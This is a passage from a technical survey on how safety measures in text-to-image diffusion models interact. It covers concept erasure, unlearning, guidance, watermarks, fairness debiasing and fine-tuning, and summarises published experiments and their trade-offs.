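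Watermarks built into a model's weights are the most vulnerable, because a later edit may change the weights that produce them. The risk depends on which part of the model holds the mark. If a developer trains the decoder to put a pattern in every image, the mark has a good chance of surviving a UCE edit to the cross-attention matrices, because that edit does not change the decoder. Fine-tuning the whole model would be riskier.

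Some watermarks depend on the same link between words and pictures that concept editing changes. *Watermarking Visual Concepts for Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a watermark that appears in images of a particular concept to make them traceable. Redirecting that concept to something generic could also remove the watermark. This matters less if the concept is gone too, but partial erasure might leave recognisable images without their watermark. *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that directly editing the cross-attention weights can disable a watermark that responds to particular words.

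That edit was deliberate, but *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) argues that concept erasure could also distort watermarks as a side effect, since both depend on which information survives the denoising steps. This is plausible but inferred from a shared mechanism. No one seems to have published measurements of a watermark in an image generator's weights before and after an edit to reduce bias or remove nudity.

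### Watermarks and other protections in small classifiers

The most careful experiments on such conflicts used image classifiers. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 small models to recognise digits, clothing, or animals and vehicles. They combined ways of proving ownership with other protections and checked whether both still worked.

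One of their watermarks trains the model to give secret, arbitrary labels to 100 unusual images. A copy of the model will give the same labels, which exposes the copying. They combined this with differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. The table shows how often the models gave the secret labels.

| Task | Watermark alone | With private training | With the watermark trained separately |
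|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97% | 36% | 97% |
| Clothing | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Animals and vehicles | 97% | 12% | 67% |

With ten possible labels, 12% is barely better than guessing. The two methods conflict because the watermark requires the model to memorise a few odd examples, which private training prevents. Training the watermark separately, without the privacy limits, solved the problem for two tasks and helped with the third. Szyller and Asokan note that it is then debatable whether the whole model is still private.

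They also tried adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for images altered to fool it. The watermark survived but weakened the protection. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% to 51% for clothing and from 82% to 65% for animals and vehicles. Watermarks and safety measures can therefore weaken each other.

Adversarial training destroyed a different mark, called radioactive data, which is closer to what artists might want. The owner of a dataset makes faint changes to some of the images, and a model trained on them then handles changed images differently from clean ones, which is evidence that it was trained on the dataset. Adversarial training reduced that difference from between 0.19 and 0.28 to 0.003 or less, too little to prove that the dataset was used. Training on the marked images separately didn't help. Szyller and Asokan point out that one company may sell the data and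 another may train the model, so a developer could erase a supplier's mark without knowing it was there.

These results don't carry over directly to debiasing or nudity removal, because the models were tiny, the protections were applied throughout training rather than as later edits, and Szyller and Asokan left combinations with fairness to future work. But an edit that doesn't explicitly preserve a watermark in an image generator's weights may remove it, just as it may remove a concept missing from the preservation list. A developer could include marked images in the retain set, or finish all other edits before adding the watermark.

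A developer could easily check whether an edit weakens the watermark by running the detector on pictures from the same prompts before and after the edit. The detection rate should be reported separately for the edited concepts, because a watermark could survive in landscapes but disappear from pictures of people, where viewers most need it.

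## Safeguards that weaken each other when combined

Two safeguards can interfere with each other even when both serve the same goal. The clearest evidence comes from moderation, where developers often combine several protections, such as guidance against many kinds of harm, guidance on top of unlearning, or edits made months apart. Fairness measures use the same weights and guidance signals, so they could have the same problems, although researchers have tested this much less.

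### One guidance signal for several harms

Safe Latent Diffusion steers images away from a single written list of harms. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that a longer list can protect less than a shorter one. They ran 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, varied the keywords the model was steered away from, and used automatic detectors to count the harmful images.

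| Keywords | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On the sexual prompts, steering away from sexual content alone removed nearly all the harmful images, but steering away from all seven categories left almost three-quarters of them. Steering away from hate reduced violent images by a third but slightly increased sexual images.

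Both effects can occur because each category has its own direction in the model's predictions. Suppose sexual content lies in the direction (1, 0) and hate in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Pushing a picture one unit away from hate moves it by (0.6, −0.8), which is 0.6 units towards sexual content. Averaging the two directions gives (0.2, 0.4). Subtracting that average removes only 0.2 units of sexual content, compared with 1 unit when the guidance targets sexual content alone. Safe Latent Diffusion makes one prediction from all the keywords together, and the result behaves like a blend, although the method doesn't calculate an average.

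Xiang and colleagues measure how much of each category's direction survives in the blend. Their formula simplifies to the cosine of the angle between the combined direction $g$ and the category's own direction $g_k$:

$$\text{retention}_k = \frac{g\cdot g_k}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the directions match, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they oppose each other. In the example, both categories score 0.45. This score understates the loss because it ignores length, and the average is less than half as long as either original direction. In real generations from sexual prompts, the score for sexual content was low, and the scores changed from step to step.

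The dilution also appears in other systems. *When Safety Collides* also tested Stable Diffusion 3, where 7.8% of images from sexual prompts were harmful with the matching keywords and 18.2% with all seven categories. With SAFREE, a method that removes unsafe components from the prompt's embeddings, the rates were 32.6% and 63.0%. The evidence that reducing one harm increases another is weaker. Steering away from hate raised the rate of sexual images by about 5 percentage points with two of the three keyword lists tested, but by 0.2 points with the most detailed list, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly.

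### Steering away from one harm at a time

The proposed repair, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), picks one category at each step. It makes a separate prediction for each category's keywords and subtracts the prediction for an empty prompt, which gives a direction $g_i$. It calculates a direction $g_p$ for the user's prompt in the same way, then chooses the category whose direction is closest:

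$$h^* = \arg\max_i \frac{g_i\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

Safe Latent Diffusion then runs as usual, but with only that category's keywords. The chosen category can change as the picture develops. The SAFREE version removes each category's component from the prompt's embedding in turn and picks the category whose removal leaves the least behind. Since the prompt stays the same throughout generation, this version presumably picks the same category every time, which may be why it helps less.

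Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on four sets of harmful prompts. The table shows the share of images that at least one of two detectors flagged.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
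| Safe Latent Diffusion with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |

CASG barely changed Safe Latent Diffusion's image quality on ordinary captions, but it raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds because every category needs its own prediction.

The biggest improvement, from 25.2% to 9.8%, depends a lot on the choice of keywords. When the researchers replaced the keywords with synonyms, Safe Latent Diffusion reached 14.8% without CASG, about two-thirds of that improvement. Adding CASG lowered the rate to 10.6%. A developer who can't spare the extra seconds might get much of the benefit from a better keyword list.

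Choosing one category is riskier when a prompt contains two harms, such as nudity and gore. Judging by the first table, the outcome would depend on which one CASG selects. Steering away from sexual content also halved the number of harmful images from violent prompts, but steering away from violence removed only about a tenth of the harmful images from sexual prompts. CASG could switch to steering away from gore once the nudity fades, but this might come too late because an image's layout settles early.

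Xiang and colleagues give no separate results for mixed prompts. An image that lost its nudity but kept its gore could still count as harmful in their tests, so the low overall rates suggest that this failure wasn't common on those benchmarks. They also tried having GPT-4o choose one category before generation. On Unsafe Diffusion, 20.1% of the resulting images were harmful, compared with 15.7% for plain Safe Latent Diffusion, which they blame partly on mixed and ambiguous prompts.

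CASG's selection rule wouldn't suit fairness guidance. A request for "a doctor" should produce varied people whether or not the picture is drifting towards nudity. If fairness were another category, the model would lose that guidance whenever the picture was closer to a harmful category. A developer would have to apply fairness guidance alongside the chosen safety direction, and could use the retention measure to check whether the two oppose each other.

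### Guidance on a model that has already unlearned

Because unlearning is imperfect, guidance can be added as a second layer of protection. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this often adds little protection and sometimes reduces it. They made four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different strengths of unlearning, using DUO, a method that trains a model on pairs of unsafe and safe images to prefer the safe ones. They tested each version on 95 adversarial prompts for nudity. The table shows how often the models avoided producing nudity. The last two columns include the repair described below.

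| Unlearning | DUO alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | Safe Latent Diffusion, repaired | SAFREE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Weak | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| Weakest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

Including a similar test on violence, ordinary guidance helped in 11 of 16 combinations, made no difference in one and lowered protection in four. Some of the gains are tiny; the rise from 92.6% to 93.7%, for example, reflects a single prompt. But guidance helped a lot against violence when unlearning was weakest, with Safe Latent Diffusion raising the success rate from 19% to 58%.

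Shin and colleagues explain that an unlearned model no longer responds to explicit words for the unwanted content, so guidance based on those words has no signal to steer away from. In the earlier example of Safe Latent Diffusion, guidance changed one component from 7 to −3 because the prediction for the list of harms (4) exceeded the one for the user's prompt (3). Suppose unlearning reduces the list's prediction to 2.2, but an adversarial prompt still produces 3. The prompt's prediction now exceeds the list's, so the method treats that component as safe and leaves it at 7. The explanation also fits the violence result, because a weakly unlearned model would still respond to the explicit words.

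The explanation fits SAFREE less well, because SAFREE changes the prompt's embeddings before the image network uses them. Perhaps most of the prompts that still get past unlearning have embeddings far from any explicit word, so SAFREE doesn't detect them either.

The repair replaces the written list of unwanted concepts with a learned embedding that represents the unwanted content as the unlearned model still encodes it, so guidance can steer away from that content. With weak unlearning, this change raised Safe Latent Diffusion's success rate at preventing nudity from 71.6% to 98.9%.

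The repaired guidance also changes pictures more. Shin and colleagues score similarity to the original model's pictures from 0 to 1, and in that case the score fell from 0.74 to 0.63. If about 93% success on nudity is enough, stronger unlearning without guidance works nearly as well. It reached 92.6% with a similarity of 0.70, while the weakest unlearning with repaired Safe Latent Diffusion reached 93.7% with a similarity of 0.71. The repair is more useful for reaching higher success rates, and for violence.

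The method also requires a collection of harmful images. In principle each unlearned model needs its own embedding, though an embedding taken from one model worked well on the other three. A developer would have to keep the embedding private, because it can also bring back the content it represents.

### What survives fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for a new style or subject, which can weaken the edit. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, using UCE and another editor, ReFACT, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.

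The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,220 anime images using full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA and DoRA train small additions to the weights. In this experiment, those additions were only in the text encoder. The researchers also used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular object or pet from a few photographs. None of this training involved gender or safety.

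The table shows what happened to UCE's edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4. To measure fairness, He and colleagues generated 30 images for each of six professions. They define their gender score as a distance from parity, but the values only make sense as the share of one gender, so the second column gives the average distance of those shares from 50%. To measure moderation, people judged images generated from 50 unsafe prompts. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter blacked out some of these images before anyone judged them.

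| Model | Average distance from even gender split | Unsafe images | Blacked-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 points | 10 | 8 |
| After the UCE edit | 5 points | 2 | 7 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 13 points | 8 | 0 |
| Then LoRA | 14 points | 11 | 4 |
| Then DoRA | 10 points | 5 | 0 |
| Then DreamBooth | 10 points | not tested | not tested |

The debiasing edit kept roughly 60% to 80% of its improvement. The moderation edit appears more fragile, since LoRA removed all of its benefit and full fine-tuning removed most of it. Some individual professions also changed a lot, which the averages do not show. The figure for teachers went from 53% to 24% after LoRA, and the figure for CEOs went from 50% to 70% after full fine-tuning.

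With only 30 images, even a perfectly balanced model would typically miss 50% by about 7 points, so the differences between fine-tuning methods may be mostly chance. If all the blacked-out images were unsafe, the edited model would have produced 9 unsafe images, compared with 8 after full fine-tuning, 5 after DoRA and 15 after LoRA, so only LoRA would have reversed the edit. On FLUX, where the filter blacked out nothing, unsafe images fell from 11 to 3 after the edit and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. This looks like a partial reversal but could also be chance. He and colleagues didn't test UCE's debiasing on FLUX.

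The paper recommends UCE as the more durable editor, but it used UCE for debiasing and ReFACT for changing facts and appearances, such as which person a title refers to. It reports that the ReFACT edits were less sensitive to fine-tuning than UCE's debiasing.

He et al. suggest that single neurons may serve several unrelated concepts, so that training on anime reactivates features related to nudity. The LoRA result may also have a simpler explanation. UCE changes matrices in the image network, and LoRA changed only the text encoder, so it left the edited matrices alone but changed their inputs. The earlier two-dimensional edit sent "nudity", at (1, 0), to (0, 0). If fine-tuning moves the word's embedding to (0.9, 0.44), the edited matrix maps it to (0.33, 0.44), which restores a third of the nudity coordinate.

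Fairness training after moderation could undo the moderation in the same way. The training rewards the model for depicting varied people but doesn't penalise the return of nudity unless the developer adds a safety term. Training on many new pictures of women could also strengthen features that the moderation had weakened. This is an inference, because He and colleagues fine-tuned on anime characters, objects and pets. Moderating last also carries a risk, since unlearning nudity can skew the gender balance.

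Developers can reapply edits after fine-tuning, as He and colleagues advise, and this is quick with UCE. When the fairness step is a training run, they could also include the moderation examples in it, which trains the model for both goals together.

### One edit at a time or all at once

Requests to remove content usually arrive one by one. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling such requests by removing 12 styles or 12 objects from a version of Stable Diffusion. One method applied each removal to the already modified model, while the other returned to the original weights each time and removed everything requested so far. With the first method, the model soon lost concepts it was supposed to keep, and after 12 removals it could no longer produce meaningful pictures. The second preserved much more, but the total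 amount of training grew faster than the number of requests.

They attribute the damage to drift, the distance $d$ between the current weights and the original ones. If $L$ is the model's loss on the concepts it should keep, then near the original weights the change in that loss is at most about

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\, d^2$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss at the original weights and $H$ measures its curvature. Drift kept growing in sequential unlearning but stayed almost constant when the model unlearned everything together. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because sequential unlearning still drifted much further when both approaches had used 2,100 training steps for six concepts. A smaller test on Stable Diffusion XL, with celebrities, also showed sequential unlearning damaging the model.

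Lee and colleagues tried several repairs, including penalizing large changes, updating only the most relevant weights, and merging models that had each unlearned one concept. They also tried removing the part of each update that would affect closely related concepts. This method best protected other styles when the model was unlearning a style, and they recommend combining it with updating only the most relevant weights.

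They also found that erasure can be abrupt. As they blended the original weights with the unlearned ones, the unwanted concept stayed fully visible up to a certain point and then vanished. A later fairness update that moved the weights slightly back toward the originals might therefore restore the concept with little warning from earlier tests.

Damage from direct edits like UCE also accumulates. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time.

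| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |

UCE removed every celebrity, including the ones it should have kept. It did similar damage when Wu and colleagues removed 100 artistic styles one after another, although Gandikota and colleagues had erased 100 artists at once with little loss. Sequential removal may not be the only reason for the difference, because Gandikota and colleagues also protected 900 other artists, while Wu and colleagues' benchmark has only 100 styles to preserve.

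Small errors add up quickly when they shift the output in the same direction. If each of 100 edits shifts the output for an unrelated prompt by 1% of its size, the total shift is about 10% when the directions are unrelated and 100% when they are identical. Wu and colleagues attribute the interference to this kind of overlap and to the edits' shared replacement word. Every celebrity edit redirects a name to "person", and each edit can also slightly change what "person" produces.

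The editor CEASE keeps the replacement word unchanged and, when it detects interference, removes from a new edit the directions that earlier edits used most. Protecting the replacement word helped more. Adding this protection to SPEED lowered FID on unrelated prompts from 107.2 to 48.6, and adding both measures lowered it to 46.2. CEASE erased less thoroughly on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 34% of the erased celebrities remained recognisable.

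The drift in "person" could matter for fairness, because many prompts for people contain that word. A hundred celebrity removals might gradually change the typical gender or race of "a person", even if no edit mentions either. Wu and colleagues didn't count the genders or races of the people generated, but a developer could check for this change by repeating a standard fairness test after every ten removals.

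One experiment seems to favour working in sequence. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to erase couches by erasing 63 variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing the variants one by one removed couches more effectively than erasing them all together. But the comparison measures only whether couches disappear. Given what Lee and colleagues found, they may have disappeared partly because repeated edits had damaged the model more generally.

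The order in which requests arrive may matter less than whether the developer handles them together. Wu and colleagues used CEASE to remove the same 100 celebrities in five random orders, and the CLIP score on unrelated prompts varied by only about 0.05. They didn't test the other editors this way, and changing the order of celebrities is much milder than changing the order of debiasing and moderation. With a fast editor such as UCE, a developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the original weights and recalculating all the edits whenever a request arrives, as long as the list stays short enough for a joint edit.

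Erasure can also interfere with diversity that a system adds by rewriting prompts. Saha and colleagues prompted models for two objects and gave an attribute only to the one they had erased, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". The attribute appeared on the other object 35% of the time in the original model and 52% to 61% of the time after erasure, depending on the method. Their benchmark doesn't include people, but a rewritten prompt such as "a Black doctor and a patient" also relies on the model attaching each description to the right person.

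## Methods and tests that handle several goals together

When developers add safeguards one at a time, the training for one does nothing to protect the others. Training for several goals together can protect all of them, but it needs a rule for which goal takes priority when they conflict.

### Weights, limits and projections

The simplest rule adds the losses. If $L_f$ measures unfairness and $L_s$ measures unsafe content, training minimises

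$$L_f + \lambda L_s$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much unfairness training can add for each unit of unsafe content it removes. At $\lambda = 2$, the limit is two units. SalUn's $\beta$ and TIME's $\lambda$ are weights of this kind. They are hard to choose in advance because the losses measure squared error in predicted noise, which doesn't convert into the percentage of images that show women or nudity. Developers usually try several values and inspect the generated images.

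A weighted sum can also miss a compromise. Suppose a developer can choose among three versions of a model. The first is exactly balanced by gender, but 10% of its images are unsafe. The second is 10 points from balance and produces no unsafe images. The third is 6 points from balance, and 6% of its images are unsafe. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the unsafe percentage, their totals are $10\lambda$, 10 and $6 + 6\lambda$. The third total is lowest only if $\lambda$ is both above 1.5 and below 0.67, so no weight selects the third version.

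A hard limit can select it. The developer minimises $L_f$ subject to $L_s \le \delta$, and with a limit of 6% the third model wins. Training programs often approximate this by minimising

$$L_f + \beta\,(L_s - \delta), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

and raising $\beta$ for as long as the model breaks the limit. The developer then chooses an acceptable amount of harm, which is easier to defend than a weight, and the program finds the weight. (For any fixed $\beta$ this is still a weighted sum, so the approximation can miss the compromise too.) Weights and limits both help a developer choose among the models that training can reach. Neither makes a better model available.

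Projection works on individual training steps. Let $f$ be the change to the weights that would most improve fairness, and $s$ the change that would most improve safety. If $f\cdot s$ is negative, the two changes partly oppose each other, and the method removes the opposing part of $f$:

$$f' = f - \frac{f\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

If $s = (1, 1)$ and $f = (2, -4)$, their dot product is −2, so $f' = (2, -4) + (1, 1) = (3, -3)$, which is at right angles to $s$. The dot product of a step with $s$ or $f$ approximates the step's progress on the corresponding goal.

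| Step | Progress on safety | Progress on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| $f + s = (3, -3)$ | 0 | 18 |
| $f' + s = (4, -2)$ | 2 | 16 |

Adding the two changes together would have cancelled all the progress on safety. Projection restores that progress and reduces the progress on fairness by a ninth. Projection can therefore remove interference that neither goal requires. But if the two changes point in exactly opposite directions, $f'$ is zero and fairness stops improving, so projection cannot resolve a direct trade-off. The calculation also holds only for small steps.

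Lee and colleagues used a projection of this kind in their sequential unlearning experiment, where it protected other styles best. A gender ratio may be harder to protect than a style because measuring it takes a batch of pictures and a classifier, while one picture is enough to check whether a style has survived. The direction to protect would therefore be much noisier.

### Learned directions in the prompt embedding

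*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one technique for both safety and fairness. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes every prompt as a grid of numbers, with 768 numbers for each of 77 tokens. The method learns a direction $d$ of the same shape and adds it to the encoded prompt $P$ with strength $\beta$, so the image network receives $P + \beta d$.

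An obvious way to find a direction is to subtract the embedding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes". When the team tried this, the clothes changed but so did much of the rest of the picture. They therefore train $d$ against the frozen image model, minimising

$$\big\lVert \epsilon(z_t, c + d) - \big[\epsilon(z_t) \pm w\,(\epsilon(z_t, c_o) - \epsilon(z_t))\big] \big\rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is a base prompt such as "a person", $c_o$ is a target such as "a male person", $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, and $w$ is a guidance strength. The plus sign trains $d$ to move a prompt towards the target, and the minus sign trains it to move the prompt away. The team uses the minus sign to train a "safe" direction from a list of 20 harms. Training all 59,136 numbers in $d$ freely distorted the pictures, so the team builds $d$ by multiplying a column of 77 numbers by a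 row of 768, which leaves 845 numbers to learn. Training the safe direction takes about 15 minutes on one GPU.

For fairness, the system picks a "male" or "female" direction at random for each image, with equal probability. This avoids UCE's loop of generating and counting pictures for every profession, and it applies to professions nobody listed. However, the system still has to detect which prompts leave gender open, which Gemini failed to do.

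| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images, I2P prompts | 40% | 12% |
| Unsafe images, adversarial violence prompts | 97.6% | 11.6% |
| Gender deviation, 36 professions | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Gender deviation, "successful" added | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Racial deviation, 36 professions | 0.55 | 0.13 |

On the gender scale, an 80–20 split scores 0.60. With 150 images per profession, choosing gender by a fair coin flip would give an average score of about 0.07, so a score of 0.19 is closer to balance than it looks. UCE scored 0.26 on the plain prompts but 0.46 when "successful" was added, presumably because it had edited the profession names but not the adjective.

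Li and colleagues measured safety with the safe direction and fairness with the demographic directions, but never scored a model with both applied. In an appendix, they add several directions together but show only sample pictures. They note that the safe direction has less effect as more directions are added.

That weakening could affect one group more than another. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is nudity, the safe direction is (−1, 0) and the learned "female" direction is (0.3, 1), because the model associates women with nudity. Their sum is (−0.7, 1), so prompts get 30% less protection when the system adds the "female" direction. If the "male" direction has no nudity component, adding it doesn't reduce the protection. Running the I2P prompts with the safe direction alone, then with "female" added, then with "male" added, would show whether this happens.

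### Separate parts for change and preservation

*RespoDiff* makes its changes at the image network's bottleneck, where the internal version of the picture is smallest. For each concept, it learns two additions to that layer. One makes the prediction for "a person" match the original model's prediction for, say, "a woman". The other pulls the combined result back towards the original model's prediction for "a person", which preserves the rest of the scene. A weight $\lambda$ controls the second addition, and varying it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a measured trade-off between fairness and quality.

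| $\lambda$ | Gender deviation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 15.63 | 29.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 14.91 | 30.67 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 14.17 | 31.24 |

Each increase improves both quality scores but worsens the gender balance. The default of 0.5 is sensible because it achieves more than half of the available improvement in CLIP score while adding very little bias.

Training two separate additions might improve both scores at once. To test this, the team trained a single addition on the weighted sum of the two losses for comparison. Its gender deviation was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for the separate additions, and its reported quality scores were worse. But those quality scores match the ones reported for $\lambda = 0$ to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. The remaining difference, 0.02 in gender deviation, is too small to show much.

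To improve safety, RespoDiff adds together an "anti-violence" and an "anti-sexual" transformation. Unsafe images on I2P fell from 27% to 16%, while FID worsened from 14.09 to 17.89. In the same table, ESD raised the unsafe rate to 32%, although Li and colleagues found that ESD cut it from 40% to 18% on the same benchmark. The two teams may have used ESD to erase different concepts. Whatever the reason, readers can't rank joint methods by comparing numbers from different papers.

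RespoDiff also works on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, though somewhat less well. It reduced gender deviation from 0.72 to 0.26 and racial deviation from 0.57 to 0.23. Each concept has its own small module, so a developer can add one later without retraining the others. As with the prompt directions, it is still an open question whether a safety module and a fairness module would weaken each other's effects.

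### Removing a concept with the smallest possible change

Most erasure methods specify what a model should stop drawing but not what it should draw instead. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, start by defining the distribution of pictures that the edited model ought to produce. Of all the distributions that contain little enough of the unwanted concept, they want the one closest to the original:

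$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{old}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[E(x)] \le \delta$$

Here $E(x)$ scores how strongly a picture $x$ shows the concept, and both quantities are averages over prompts. This is a hard limit on one goal with another goal optimised beneath it. The solution, for each prompt $y$, is

$$p^*(x\mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

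where $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Pictures that show the concept become rarer, and pictures with a score of zero keep their relative odds. If the old model drew beaches twice as often as forests, and neither contains the concept, the new one does too.

TILDE computes $E(x)$ from CLIP's similarity between the picture and a few descriptions of the concept, and sets it to zero below a threshold. It then trains a small add-on so that each denoising step favours noisy images that are likely to end as acceptable pictures. In practice, the team sets the penalty strength by hand instead of fixing $\delta$, and they acknowledge that this turns the hard limit back into a weighted objective.

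These are averages for removing three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5, as judged by a vision-language model:

| Method | Target style gone | Related styles kept | Unrelated content kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% |
| CA | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| MACE | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% |

TILDE is only slightly better than CA here, but its advantage is larger for objects, where it removed 97% of the target compared with CA's 61%. But TILDE also kept fewer related objects, 72% compared with 91% for CA. Training TILDE takes three to five hours per concept, compared with under a minute for UCE.

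An experiment with Pikachu shows why the choice of target distribution matters. When George and colleagues trained the model only to maximise a reward for avoiding Pikachu, it avoided the character almost as well as TILDE, but recognition of unrelated content fell from 88% to 33%. A reward for safety alone does nothing to preserve the variety of pictures a model draws, or presumably the variety of people in them.

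### Why exact removal still changes group shares

Even if TILDE reached its target distribution perfectly, the mix of people in its pictures could change. Suppose a share $p_g$ of a model's pictures show group $g$, and a fraction $a_g$ of those contain the unwanted concept. Exact removal leaves $p_g(1 - a_g)$ of the group's pictures, and the remaining pictures expand in proportion to fill the gap. The new share is

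$$p_g' = \frac{p_g(1-a_g)}{\sum_h p_h(1-a_h)}$$

If a model draws women and men equally often and loses 20% of its pictures of women and 5% of its pictures of men, women's share falls from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), or 45.7%. The shares stay the same only if every group loses the same fraction. A penalty that makes unwanted pictures rarer without eliminating them also shifts the shares this way, but each group loses a smaller fraction.

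Researchers often treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal result of unlearning, and George and colleagues use models of this kind as the reference for one of their scores. But retraining without that data can make a model draw fewer women, just as filtering the training data can. An unlearned model could therefore match the reference perfectly and still draw fewer women than the original model.

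The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of a measured shift is unavoidable. In the unlearning experiment by Wei and colleagues, 16.7% of the original model's images from the I2P prompts contained nudity. If half of all the images showed women, and all the removed images came from that half, women would still make up 33.3 / 83.3, or 40%, of what remained. Exact removal would have changed the balance even less on the neutral prompts where Wei and colleagues counted women, because nudity is much rarer there. After unlearning with SalUn, the model produced almost no images of women, so nearly all of that bias must have come from the method rather than from the removal of nudity itself.

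To keep the groups balanced, a developer has to add the desired shares $q_g$ as a further constraint. The solution then multiplies the probability of each picture by a factor for its group:

$$p^*(x\mid y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}\,w_{g(x)}$$

For exact removal, $w_g$ is $q_g$ divided by $p_g(1-a_g)$. In the example, the factors are 0.5 / 0.40 = 1.25 for women and 0.5 / 0.475 = 1.05 for men. Acceptable pictures of women become 25% more likely and those of men 5% more likely. None of the unwanted pictures remain, and the split between women and men is even.

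Removing a concept is compatible with balancing groups as long as the model can still draw some acceptable pictures of each group. A policy that forbids every picture of a group in some setting makes the two goals incompatible, as a ban on bare chests would for some traditional dress. Other conflicts come from the limits of training and detectors. The extra factor resembles OpenAI's reweighting of filtered data, but it aims for a chosen ratio instead of the original one. It requires a classifier that assigns each picture to a group, and it should apply only to prompts that leave the group open. This extension follows from the mathematics, but George and colleagues didn't test it or report any demographic shares.

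An imprecise detector would add to the shift. The team typically sets TILDE's threshold so that 5% to 10% of acceptable pictures score above it and receive some penalty. Suppose the acceptable pictures are split equally between women and men, 10% of them score above the threshold, and four-fifths of that 10% show women because CLIP associates women with nudity. Up to 16% of the acceptable pictures of women would then become rarer, compared with up to 4% of the acceptable pictures of men.

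### Testing fairness, toxicity and privacy on the same models

Developers can only see these conflicts if they measure all the goals on the same model. T2ISafety, the benchmark by Li and colleagues (a different Li), comes closest to doing so. It has 12 tasks in three areas:

- **Fairness** covers gender, age and race, with 236 prompts of the form "a person who is/has …".
- **Toxicity** covers sexual, hateful, humiliating, violent, illegal and disturbing content, with 1,787 prompts.
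- **Privacy** covers public figures, identity documents and violations of intellectual property, with 646 prompts.

The intellectual-property task makes the benchmark partly relevant to provenance. ImageGuard, a model trained on 68,000 hand-labelled pictures, scores the images. The team tested 12 diffusion models and three models that handle text and images together. The table shows five of the 15. In the fairness column, 0 means an even split between groups and 1 means that everyone belongs to one group. The other columns give the share of safe images.

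| Model | Gender | Race | Toxicity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.286 | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.090 | 0.288 | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.008 | 0.204 | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| PixArt-α | 0.168 | 0.833 | 50.1% | 35.6% |
| Show-o | 0.394 | 0.538 | 54.9% | 74.2% |

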